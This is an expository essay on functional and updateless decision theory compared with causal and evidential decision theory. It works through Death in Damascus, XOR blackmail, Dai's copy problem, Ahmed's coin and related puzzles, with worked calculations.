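*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an Arbital article, counts it as an advantage of these theories that the agent chooses "in a single sweep". It also argues that an agent should at least correctly predict the result of the act it actually chooses. The FDT traveller values staying at $0, stays, and gets $0. The causal deliberator at equilibrium values each city at $499.50 and then gets either $0 or −$1. A causal decision theorist can reply that the $499.50 is used only to rank the acts, not to forecast the result. This reply is fair as long as none of the traveller's other decisions depends on the size of the figure.

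### Knowing the algorithm without knowing its output

To set the right variable, an FDT agent needs a description of its own algorithm, including the inputs P and G. This looks circular because G contains a variable whose name refers to G. A complete description of the agent would seem to contain a description of that description, and so on without end.

A technique called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, avoids the regress. Consider this instruction:

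> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction itself. The instruction needs to contain only a copy of its first half and a rule for producing the rest, not a complete copy of itself. Computer programs can use the same trick. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

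You can have a description of an algorithm without knowing its output, just as you can write down "6288 + 1048" without adding it up. The traveller can therefore know exactly how he makes decisions before he knows what he will decide. The self-observing causal agent needs to know what he will decide, or at least have a probability for his own choice.

Knowing its own algorithm can lead an agent to reason badly. Yudkowsky's 2009 post gives the example of an agent choosing between numbered acts, each worth its own number. The agent values act 7 at 7 and then considers act 6. Because it knows that it always picks the best act, it infers that if it picked act 6, act 6 would have to be worth at least 7, when it is in fact worth 6. After valuing staying at 0, the traveller could make the same mistake and infer that if he fled, fleeing would have to be worth at least 0.

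When the agent intervenes on the formula's output, it sets the output directly and disconnects it from the calculation that would normally determine it, so it can't infer from "I flee" that "fleeing must have been best". Yudkowsky suggests that this may also stop an infinite regress, in which the formula would have to predict its own output to produce it.

The full theory assumes that an agent has a complete description of its own algorithm, which no human has. According to Arbital, nobody has yet worked out a version for agents with only partial knowledge of how they decide. The three-step calculation, however, only requires the traveller to know that Death's prediction will match whatever he concludes.

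### Why certainty does not reopen the question

Suppose the traveller has finished the calculation and is certain that he will stay and that Death is in Damascus. A causal agent with the same certainty would have a strong reason to leave.

If the FDT traveller reconsiders fleeing, he sets the output to "flee" again and recomputes everything that depends on it, including Death's location. So his certainty that Death is in Damascus doesn't carry over to this scenario, where Death is in Aleppo and he loses a dollar. Each time he repeats the calculation, he gets 0 for staying and −1 for fleeing.

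Yudkowsky and Soares give the same answer to a common objection about Newcomb's problem. The objection is that if an FDT agent is almost certain that she will take only the opaque box, and so 99% certain that it contains the million, she should take the other $1,000 as well. They reply that when she considers taking both boxes, she considers a case in which her algorithm returned a different answer, and in that case the opaque box is probably empty.

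At least one of these scenarios is mathematically impossible. If the traveller's algorithm returns "stay" on its actual inputs, it could no more have returned "flee" on them than 6288 + 1048 could have been 7337. Yudkowsky points out that an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know which outputs are impossible. He argues that even a confident guess isn't knowledge of a logical fact if the agent admits the slightest chance that more thought will change its answer. This explains how deliberation can start, but it helps less once the traveller has finished deliberating and is completely certain of his answer. He then needs an account of what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true.

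### Cases where FDT and EDT disagree

In Death in Damascus, FDT and EDT assign the same values to both acts. The FDT node has no arrows leading into it, and the traveller's act always matches its output, so setting the output has the same effect on his beliefs about Death as learning what he did. But the two theories differ when the agent's act is correlated with something that doesn't depend on its algorithm, so FDT is not just EDT described in terms of algorithms.

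In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1. It then believes that it would take the $100 only if a ray had hit it, so EDT values the $100 at −$900 and recommends the $1, which confirms the agent's initial belief. Under FDT, the frequency of cosmic rays doesn't depend on the algorithm's output, so the agent takes the $100.

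The main example is XOR Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.) A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

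- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

She receives the letter, which explains all this. Under EDT, she should pay, because given that the letter has arrived, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000.

Under FDT, she sets the output that her algorithm gives when its input includes the letter. One arrow runs from that output to whether the predictor sends the letter, but none runs to the termites. If the chance of termites was 10% before the letter came, the results are:

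| Output on receiving the letter | If she has termites | If she has no termites | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, −1,000,000 | Letter, −1,000 | −100,900 |
| Refuse | Letter, −1,000,000 | No letter, 0 | −100,000 |

Refusing is better by $900. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* also favors refusing, but by $1,000, because it counts the payment even when she has termites and no letter comes.) The calculation uses the 10% probability from before the letter arrived, which is a first sign that FDT is really ranking policies.

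We can see why she should refuse by imagining 1,000 homeowners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse. In each group, 100 have termites. Among the payers, the 900 without termites get letters and lose $1,000 each. Among the refusers, the 100 with termites get letters and pay nothing. Every payer who gets a letter can infer that her house is sound, but being willing to pay didn't protect any houses from termites. It only changed which homeowners got letters, and it cost the payers $900,000 in total.

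Self-observation doesn't help the evidential agent here. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she pays even if she knows herself perfectly, and even if she already knows that she is going to pay. An agent using CDT refuses, because she treats both the letter and the termites as fixed, so paying only costs her $1,000. If she has termites, however, she evaluates paying by imagining that she pays after getting the letter, even though the perfect predictor would never have sent it to someone with termites who pays.

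Murder Lesion, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes from Joyce, is a harder case for FDT. Someone is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. 20% of people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot and certain to miss. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Someone who shoots therefore has a two-in-three chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth about −16.7 under EDT.

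FDT's answer depends on how the lesion influences the act. The lesion can't change the output of FDT(P, G), because a brain lesion can't alter the value of a mathematical function. In the version the paper works through, some people shoot or hold fire automatically, and the lesion affects which they do. FDT's output affects only what the rest do, and 20% of them have the lesion. For them, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends it.

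The paper accepts that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attributes this to factors outside FDT's control. That is reasonable in this version of the case, but the paper also says the correct answer could change if the details were filled in differently. Applying FDT here therefore takes more information than applying EDT, since the statistics alone don't show which correlations pass through the algorithm.

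### Timeless decision theory and Spohn's causal version

FDT developed from Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. The 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* states that theory in one sentence: an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, wherever else that computation is running. The 2010 paper explains the procedure at greater length but postpones a formal version because Yudkowsky wanted to add steps related to Jeffrey's ratifiability. By 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares were presenting FDT's lack of a ratification procedure as one of its advantages.

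Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, arrived at a similar structure within CDT. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality was a poor sort of rationality. His solution separates the act from the decision, which is a state of the agent's mind that causes both the act and the prediction. All the arrows in his graph are causal, and an agent who understands this structure decides to take one box.

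Spohn finds the idea easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention. By noon the scan will be over and you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you can't form the intention tonight. Spohn replies that a real decision tonight causes both the scanner's reading and tomorrow's drinking, so you should decide to drink and then do so without reconsidering.

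Spohn then simplifies the graph by removing the decision node. This leaves an arrow from the act to the prediction, which represents their common cause even though it looks like backward causation. In the simplified graph, the agent can evaluate each act directly, without assigning a probability to its own choice. This fits Spohn's long-standing view that such probabilities have no place in deliberation. If we apply the method to Death in Damascus, an arrow runs from the traveller's act to Death's location. Staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1, as under FDT.

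Spohn's version requires the decision to come before the prediction, though it doesn't require anyone to reason about mathematical impossibilities. In Newcomb's problem, people usually hear about the boxes only after the predictor has finished. Spohn answers that a rational agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and may discover this by deliberating, much as most people believed that there are no polar bears in Africa before they ever considered the question. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. The traveller would likewise need to have been committed to staying before he met Death in the marketplace. FDT doesn't need an early decision, because the output of a function, like the value of a sum, doesn't occur at a particular time.

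## Choosing a policy before hearing Death's warning

In the standard case, the traveller starts to deliberate after Death has spoken to him. He works out where Death will be for each choice he might make, but takes the warning itself for granted. The homeowner couldn't take her termite letter for granted, because the predictor decided whether to send it by working out how she would respond. If Death decides whom to warn in a similar way, the traveller's response to a warning affects how often he hears one, and perhaps how often he dies. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, handles such problems by ranking policies before taking any observation into account.

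### Why rank policies

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to argue for ranking policies, and Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with smaller sums. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

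An agent using CDT or EDT takes the letter as given. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so it pays. The blackmailer runs the program because she can foresee this. An agent that ranks policies instead compares always paying when such a letter comes with always refusing. A policy of paying results in the letter and costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs nothing because the blackmailer never runs the program.

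Refusing can still be the better policy even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly predicts that 0.09% of those who would refuse will pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 cost of paying, so the agent refuses even after it has received the letter and while the program is running. If her error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that ranks policies can always pick the policy of doing whatever looks best given what it has seen. So, judged before the observation, it can't do worse than an agent that simply updates on what it sees. That policy is usually the best one, but the two methods choose differently when what the agent sees depends on how it would respond to seeing it.

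Ranking policies isn't enough, because a causal agent could do that too. Such an agent would refuse to pay an ordinary blackmailer, but it would still pay one who based her prediction on a copy of its program that she stole earlier, because nothing the agent does now can cause that copy to behave differently. Death likewise predicted the traveller's choice before the traveller began to think. UDT therefore also treats the agent as setting the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm is run or predicted.

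### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai's first version of the theory, now called UDT1, chose one act at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out its rule. When the algorithm receives an input *x*, it values each possible output *y* as

EU(y) = Σ M(x, y, E) × U(E)

Here *E* is a complete history of the parts of the world the agent cares about, and U(E) is the utility of that history. M(x, y, E) is the probability that *E* would happen if the algorithm returned *y* on input *x*, and the sum runs over all possible histories. The input only identifies which output the agent is setting and doesn't rule out any histories, so UDT1 already doesn't update on observations.

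In 2010, Dai described a problem that UDT1 seems to get wrong. Omega, a powerful being, tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. You are copy 1. Each copy must pick A or B without talking to the other. If the copies pick different letters, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything.

To evaluate picking A, copy 1 needs to know what copy 2 would do if copy 1 picked A. If copy 2 would also pick A, then by symmetry it would also match a choice of B, so both options look worthless even though $10 is available. If copy 2 would instead pick the opposite letter, both options are worth $10, and copy 1 may as well pick A. But copy 2 runs the same program, so it picks A too, and they get nothing.

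Dai's remedy, UDT1.1, is to put the input aside at first and value whole policies:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Now *f* is a map that assigns an act to every possible input, and M(f, E) is the probability that *E* would happen if the algorithm implemented that map. The agent finds the map with the highest value, *f\**, and only then looks at its input *x* and performs *f\**(x). For the two copies there are four maps:

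| Act on seeing "1" | Act on seeing "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps are tied for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, for instance by taking the map that comes first alphabetically. Copy 1 then picks A and copy 2 picks B.

A better M could let UDT1 choose correctly if M already contained the solution. If copy 1 were already sure that copy 2 would pick B, it would see that A was the better choice, but UDT1 doesn't explain how M would come to contain that fact. Dai's remedy also has a limit, since two agents with different programs might break the tie differently.

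From here on, "UDT" means the version that ranks policies. On Arbital, FDT has the same form, a choice among maps from sense data to acts. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer that form, but they use the simpler one that chooses single acts, because they have found the two forms to differ only in some problems with several agents. The traveller has one reply to choose, so the simpler form would work equally well for him. His choice depends on whether he treats the warning as given.

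### Whom Death can warn

In the version of the story in *Death in Damascus*, falling roof tiles kill the man in Aleppo. Death has foreseen that the man will go to a city where an accident will kill him, and doesn't follow him there.

A Death of this kind can't warn everyone who is about to die. Suppose that an accident will kill a man tomorrow if he stays in Damascus, that Aleppo is safe, and that he would flee there if warned. If Death tells him that he will die tomorrow, he goes to Aleppo and lives, so the warning was false. If Death says nothing, he stays in Damascus and dies.

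Death therefore needs a rule for deciding whom to warn, and the article offers two. Under both of them, Death checks each day whether telling a person about an appointment with him would lead to that person's death the next day. If it would, he tells them. The rules differ in what he does otherwise:

- Rule K: Death stays silent and lets events run, even if the person then dies without warning.
- Rule L: Death stays silent and spares the person.

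A complete policy for the traveller covers days with a warning and days without one. We assume he spends days without a warning in Damascus, since someone who went to Aleppo on those days too would in effect have moved there. That leaves two policies for days with a warning. A stayer remains in Damascus, and a fleer goes to Aleppo.

The termite letter is a close parallel. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, an unnamed correspondent suggests to Soares that refusing to pay is the best strategy at the start, but that paying is best once the letter has come. Soares replies that the homeowner's policy controls only when the letter comes, not whether there are termites.

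The traveller's policy likewise doesn't affect which cities will be dangerous tomorrow, but it determines when Death warns him. A stayer hears from Death on days when staying in Damascus would kill him, and a fleer on days when going to Aleppo would. Unlike the homeowner's reply, which can't save her house, the traveller's policy can also save his life under Rule L, because Death has to spare him if a warning wouldn't lead to his death.

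### The two rules with numbers

Let the chance that Damascus would be fatal to the traveller on a given day be d = 0.001, and let the chance for Aleppo be a = 0.0005, independently of Damascus. Ignore the fare for now. There are four kinds of day:

| Where an accident is waiting | Chance | Stayer, either rule | Fleer, Rule K | Fleer, Rule L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither city | 0.9985005 | Silence, lives | Silence, lives | Silence, lives |
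| Damascus only | 0.0009995 | Warning, dies | Silence, dies in Damascus | Silence, Death spares him |
| Aleppo only | 0.0004995 | Silence, lives | Warning, dies in Aleppo | Warning, dies in Aleppo |
| Both cities | 0.0000005 | Warning, dies | Warning, dies in Aleppo | Warning, dies in Aleppo |

Adding up the days on which each man dies gives

Stayer, either rule: d = 0.001

Fleer, Rule K: a + (1 − a)d = 0.0014995

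Fleer, Rule L: a = 0.0005

Under Rule K, fleeing never saves the traveller. When only Damascus is dangerous, Death doesn't warn him, because fleeing would save him. When only Aleppo is dangerous, a traveller who flees after a warning dies there. On one day, 2,000 of two million travellers whose policy is to stay would die, compared with 2,999 of two million whose policy is to flee when warned. Of those 2,999, 1,000 would die after a warning and 1,999 without one. *Death in Damascus* calls staying "decisively optimal" under this rule.

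Under Rule L, Death spares those 1,999 fleers. Only 1,000 die, half as many as among the stayers, so fleeing is the better policy.

The traveller doesn't know which rule Death follows. Let *k* be his probability for Rule K, with the rest on Rule L. A fleer's chance of dying is then

k × [a + (1 − a)d] + (1 − k) × a = a + k(1 − a)d

Staying is better when this is greater than *d*, which means

k > (d − a) / [(1 − a)d] = 0.0005 / 0.0009995 ≈ 0.50

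So he should stay if he thinks Rule K is more likely than Rule L, and flee if he thinks the reverse. Ignoring the fare makes little difference, because someone who flees pays it only when Death warns him, which happens on one day in 2,000. If his life is worth $1,000 and the fare is $1, including the fare moves the threshold from 0.50025 to 0.49975. Mixing the two policies with a pseudo-random coin wouldn't help him either. Death can foresee how the coin will fall, so his chance of dying would lie between those of the two pure policies.

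If Death follows Rule L, Aleppo may not be the best place to go. *Death in Damascus* suggests hiding somewhere as safe as possible, perhaps near the emergency room of a well-managed hospital. If *h* is the chance that the refuge would be fatal, it replaces *a* in the formula. For small chances, the threshold is then close to 1 − h/d, so what matters is how dangerous the refuge is compared with Damascus:

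| Chance that the refuge would be fatal | Probability of Rule K above which staying is better |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (as dangerous as Damascus) | 0 |
| 0.0009 | 0.10 |
| 0.0005 (Aleppo) | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 (a good hospital, say) | 0.90 |
| 0 | None |

With the hospital available, the traveller should stay in Damascus only if he is at least 90% sure of Rule K. Staying is better under Rule K only because the hospital carries some risk. If it were perfectly safe, someone who planned to hide there would never hear a warning under Rule K and would die exactly as often as someone who planned to stay, and under Rule L he would never die.

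### Why there is no single verdict

The main FDT papers, Yudkowsky and Soares's and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, both begin with an agent who has already heard that Death is coming. Neither makes the warning depend on how the agent would respond, so in both the agent stays, as in the standard case.

That answer suits a Death who travels, such as the one with the appointment book in Gibbard and Harper. Under a third rule, Death first decides who will die on each day, without considering how they would respond to a warning, and then predicts where each of them will be. He can truthfully warn everyone in the book because he will go wherever they go. People who stay and people who flee are equally likely to be in the book, so they die equally often, but those who flee also pay for the journey. UDT therefore recommends staying under this rule, in agreement with the FDT papers. If the traveller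 gives this rule some probability alongside K and L, which policy leads to fewer deaths still depends only on how likely K is relative to L.

Logical decision theory thus gives no single recommendation for the usual story, because a man who hears Death's warning, runs, and dies in Aleppo could have met Death under any of the three rules. UDT recommends staying under two of them, and leaving under Rule L if the refuge is safer than Damascus.

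Under Rule L, the updateless step changes what the traveller does. If he treats the warning as given, he knows that whichever city he chooses will be fatal, because Death speaks only to people whom the warning will lead to their deaths. Staying then saves him the fare, whichever rule Death follows. A UDT traveller who thinks Rule L likely enough will flee anyway, knowing that he is about to die in Aleppo. His policy benefits him on the other days, when it obliges Death to spare him. Critics object that cases that haven't happened shouldn't count.

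The simpler form of FDT would also recommend fleeing under Rule L if its graph had an arrow from the traveller's reply to the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares include such an arrow in both of their blackmail problems. The FDT papers and the updateless treatment therefore differ over how Death chooses whom to warn, not over how the traveller should choose once that is settled.

*Death in Damascus* accepts that the traveller may have no authoritative information about Death's rule. As a Bayesian, he must still guess a probability. With Aleppo as the refuge, a guess near one half leaves the policies almost tied, so a small change in it reverses the recommendation.

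The warning wouldn't help the traveller guess which rule Death follows, because under either rule a stayer hears one with probability 0.001 and a fleer with probability 0.0005. Other people's deaths would be better evidence. If Death applied Rule L to everyone, nobody would die without a warning. So a traveller whose neighbours have died without meeting Death the day before has good reason to think that Rule L is false, and therefore to stay.

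UDT can use this evidence even though it is "updateless". The traveller can choose a policy of doing one thing if Death's warning comes after unwarned deaths among the neighbours, and another if it comes without them. Those deaths don't depend on how he would reply to Death, so he reaches the same answer by ranking such policies as he would by updating on the deaths in the ordinary way.

### What "in one sweep" means

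According to *Death in Damascus*, an updateless agent computes its reply "in one sweep", without observing itself or looking for a self-ratifying choice. In the worked example, the formulas include the chances of an accident in each city and the probability of Rule K, but not the probability that the traveller will flee. He calculates the value of each policy once and chooses the better one.

The traveller does not have to predict himself, but he now needs an opinion about why Death spoke to him. A causal agent does not need one, because it treats the warning as a settled fact and the warning is equally likely under Rules K and L.

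An agent that values every policy once might also do far more work than one that goes through dozens of rounds of deliberation about two acts, because the number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible observations. With two acts and two observations there are four policies, as in Dai's example. With ten observations there are 1,024, and with thirty there are more than a billion.

Before the sweep can start, the agent needs a model of each policy's consequences. McAllister writes this model as the function M. Dai calls it a "mathematical intuition", and McAllister remarks that Dai doesn't explain precisely how it works. According to Arbital, nobody has fully formalised the step from "my algorithm outputs this policy" to the probabilities of outcomes.

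Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that uses a graph, as FDT does, but sets the algorithm's node to whole policies. The graph is hard to construct because it has to include every copy of the algorithm, even one written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It also has to include processes that match the algorithm only some of the time, such as an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the story, the traveller knows that Death predicts him perfectly, so he avoids most of this work, but he still has to supply the possible rules, their probabilities, and the danger in each city.

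## Tests with bets, a random coin and a third destination

The theories lead to nearly the same outcome in the standard case. An FDT traveller stays in Damascus, dies and gets $0. A causal traveller who follows the equilibrium mixture also dies, but he flees with probability 0.4995, which costs him about 50 cents on average. A causal traveller who uses Joyce's permission to pick either city might stay every time and do exactly as well as the FDT traveller.

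The gap widens once the traveller has something to buy or a third place to go. When the causal traveller stops deliberating, he gives each city a roughly even chance of being safe, although he knows he will die in whichever one he picks. That estimate costs him at most a dollar in the standard case, but other decisions depend on it in the variants below.

### A ticket that pays survivors

In *Death in Damascus*, a bookmaker offers the traveller a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if he survives. He has to choose a city and decide about the ticket at the same moment, so he has four options. If fleeing is free and his life is worth $1,000, the payoffs are:

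| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, no ticket | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee, no ticket | 1,000 | 0 |
| Stay, ticket | −1 | 1,010 |
| Flee, ticket | 1,010 | −1 |

At equilibrium, the causal traveller thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. He therefore values going to a city at $500 without the ticket and at 0.5 × 1,010 + 0.5 × (−1) = $504.50 with it. He buys the ticket because he values it at $4.50 more than its price, and he would have paid up to $5.50. But Death is always in the city he chooses, so the ticket never pays and he loses $1 every time.

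Under FDT, setting the output to accepting the ticket and going to either city puts Death in that city, so the payoff is −1. The payoff without the ticket is 0, so the FDT traveller refuses it, as does the evidential traveller.

No opinion about Death's location would make a causal traveller refuse the ticket. His chances of being safe in the two cities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, and the ticket is a good buy for anyone whose chance of survival is above one in eleven. His mistake, if it is one, therefore doesn't come from deliberating too little or too much. The man who thought Aleppo was 99.99% safe would value the ticket at almost $10 above its price. Once he had set out and realised that it was worthless, the bookmaker could buy it back for a cent and keep 99 cents.

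The same traveller buys the ticket only when it is part of his choice of city. He would refuse it an hour earlier, because he would treat his coming choice as an event to predict and would predict that it would kill him. He would also refuse it an hour later, because he would know which city he was in and therefore where Death was.

Joyce's published work doesn't mention the ticket, but it does answer the general complaint that a causal agent acts on estimates he is about to abandon. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), which requires an agent to deliberate until he reaches equilibrium, compares him to a blackjack player who can look at her face-down card for free and so should look before she asks for another. At equilibrium, the traveller has no free information left to gather. He can learn where Death is only by making an irrevocable choice, when it is too late to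 use the information.

Joyce adds that an agent should discount a regret it foresees unless it expects the regret to be warranted, meaning that the regret would still be appropriate if the agent knew all the relevant facts. His example is Murder Lesion, in which a would-be assassin may miss because of a brain lesion. At equilibrium she thinks she is 25% likely to have the lesion. If she shoots, she will regret it, because shooting is evidence of the lesion. But she thinks the regret is only 25% likely to be warranted, so she doesn't let it decide whether she shoots.

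This reply is hard to extend to a perfect predictor, because the traveller already knows that his regret will be warranted whichever city he picks. Joyce considers a similar case, in which the lesion and shooting go together so reliably that a shooter has less than one chance in a billion of hitting. He still holds that the agent should be indifferent, because people who refrain almost always pass up a very good chance to kill the despot. He suspects that anyone who disagrees has stopped thinking of the agent as free to choose.

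That answer is consistent, and a causal theorist can apply it to the ticket. For someone going to Damascus, the ticket is a bet that Death is in Aleppo, and before choosing he thinks this is 50% likely. But he has also agreed that he will certainly die. To buy the ticket, he has to treat a bet on his survival as a good one while being sure he will lose it.

### A coin that Death cannot predict

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed gives the traveller a chance to escape. *Cheating Death in Damascus* retells the case with fleeing free and a seller who offers, for $1, a truly indeterministic coin that the traveller can use to choose his city. Death can predict whether he will buy the coin, but can predict how it will land no better than chance. If the traveller doesn't buy it, Death predicts him perfectly.

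Under FDT, either city is worth 0. The coin is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499, so the traveller buys it, as he would at any price below $500. EDT gives the same values.

Under CDT, let *q* again be the probability that Death is in Damascus:

U(stay) = 1,000(1 − q)

U(flee) = 1,000q

U(coin) = ½ × 1,000(1 − q) + ½ × 1,000q − 1 = 499

The first two add up to $1,000, so the better city is worth at least $500 whatever *q* is. The coin is worth the average of the two cities, $500, minus its price, so the causal traveller never buys it. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018), an undergraduate dissertation that defends CDT, reproduces Ahmed's own proof, which reaches the same result using four states, one for each combination of Death's location and how the coin lands.

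Half of those who buy the coin survive, and everyone who refuses it dies. *Cheating Death in Damascus* expresses doubt that even committed causal theorists would refuse it in real life, though according to a note, some other version of CDT might recommend buying it.

#### Whether Death can predict how the traveller breaks a tie

A causal traveller at equilibrium is undecided, so something other than deliberation has to send him to one city or the other. Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, argues that the force of Ahmed's case depends on whether Death can predict that. With a life worth $1,000 and a coin costing $1, his four cases come out as follows:

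| What Death can predict | Average for the undecided causal traveller | Average for the evidential traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaking | 500 | 499 |
| The coin only | 500 | 0 |
| The tie-breaking only | 0 | 499 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Schwarz concludes that two of the four cases count against EDT, and only one against CDT. But in those two cases the CDT traveller can randomise in his head for free, which the EDT traveller apparently can't do. If an EDT or FDT traveller could choose to leave the decision to his own unpredictable tie-breaking, he would value that option at $500 and do just as well as the CDT traveller.

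In Ahmed's case, Death can predict the tie-breaking but not the coin. Schwarz thinks CDT has no equilibrium there. Choosing either city is unstable, as in the standard case, and so is indecision between them. Buying the coin is unstable too. If the traveller is certain he will buy it, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would rather save the dollar and go straight to Aleppo. Schwarz admits that this is awkward. A possible backup rule he suggests, which ranks the unstable states, would favour buying the coin, with a value of $499.

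He also tries to weaken the intuition that buying the coin is obviously right. Suppose the traveller has to give up his arms for the coin instead of a dollar. EDT still recommends buying it if he values an even chance of survival more than his arms. But a traveller confident that he will make this trade would think that he could go straight to Aleppo instead and have the same chance of survival with his arms intact. Schwarz suggests that people may favour the coin because they assume some option must be rational and can see that neither city is.

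Under FDT, only travellers who actually use the coin have an even chance of escaping Death. If the algorithm of the man who wants to keep his arms sent him straight to Aleppo, Death would have foreseen it and gone there.

#### Penalty kicks

Lu asks why anyone would pay for the merchant's coin when he could toss his own penny. Tossing the penny helps only if Death can't predict how it will land. Lu thinks that Ahmed has tacitly stipulated that Death can, and doubts that the stipulation makes sense. If Death relies on the traveller's past behaviour, he has no earlier meeting with the traveller to go on. If he simulates the traveller's reasoning, the simulation will end at the same even split between the cities, without settling on one.

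The second half of this argument seems mistaken, because Death can simulate both the reasoning and whatever breaks the tie. A process can look random to the person it happens in and still be predictable to someone who knows how it works.

Lu then compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot at the last instant but leaves a small scar. In the first version, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face until the ball leaves the ground. The gadget spoils his prediction, so the kicker should use it, and CDT also recommends this. In the second, once the kicker steps onto the pitch, the goalkeeper makes up his mind and closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget would now only give the kicker a scar, and that people favour Ahmed's coin because they mistake his case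 for the first version.

The comparison shows that the timing matters to CDT, but it is less clear that the timing changes what the kicker should do. If the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots with his eyes closed, kickers who aim for themselves score once in a hundred attempts and those who use the gadget score fifty times, so many people will still want the gadget. Lu concedes that causal agents will do badly in Ahmed's case if it is coherent and they have no free randomiser, but blames the situation for putting them at a disadvantage.

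#### Deciding in one stage or two

Gallow's review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* uses a case about poison to explain Joyce's reply to Ahmed in a 2018 chapter. You must drink from one of two vials. An evil genius has poisoned the one she predicted you would choose, and she is right 60% of the time. For a small fee, you can let a coin that she can't predict choose for you. On Joyce's view, you deliberate until you are equally inclined to take either vial, and then you pick one. "Pick" is a technical term for selecting among equally good options by a process that doesn't depend on their utilities, which Joyce calls "inherently arational".

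Joyce points out that CDT gives different advice if you decide about the coin first and choose a vial later. When you decide about the coin, you know that the vial you pick later is 60% likely to be poisoned. Using the coin lowers that to 50%, so CDT recommends paying for it. Joyce suggests that people who want to pay in the original case are confusing it with this one.

If the traveller can decide now whether to use the coin or leave the choice until later, the coin is worth $499 and waiting is worth nothing. If he has to choose among Damascus, Aleppo and the coin all at once, the coin is still worth $499, but each city is worth $500.

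Gallow, who calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist, can't see why the number of stages should matter so much. While you are deliberating, your pick is still in the future in both versions, and in both you will more likely than not pick the poison. According to Joycean CDT, you should pick a vial but never choose to put yourself in a position to pick one. Joyce can answer that "pick a vial" isn't one of the three options in the original case, and that each individual vial is a permissible option. That is true, but the causal agent still relies on a process that it would pay to avoid if it could do so a moment earlier.

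Ahmed uses a similar gap in *Frustration and Delay*. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000 and the other is empty. You can take either box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. Someone has already used a brain scan to predict which box you will end up with, and the million is in the other one. Under CDT, at least one box looks worth $500,000 or more if you take it now. If you wait, you expect your later self to take the empty box, so waiting looks worth only about $1,000. You therefore decline the $1,000 and take a box now, which turns out to be empty.

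### Selling boxes to a causal agent

The traveller's losses are easy to blame on the bad position Death puts him in before anyone offers him a coin or a ticket. By contrast, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale that the buyer can decline at no cost. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

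A box that the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing the money, so buying one has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT and FDT both recommend not buying.

A causal buyer holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1, and a purchase of box 2. Then

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

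These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3. Buying that box appears to give an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The causal buyer therefore buys it, but loses 25 cents on average.

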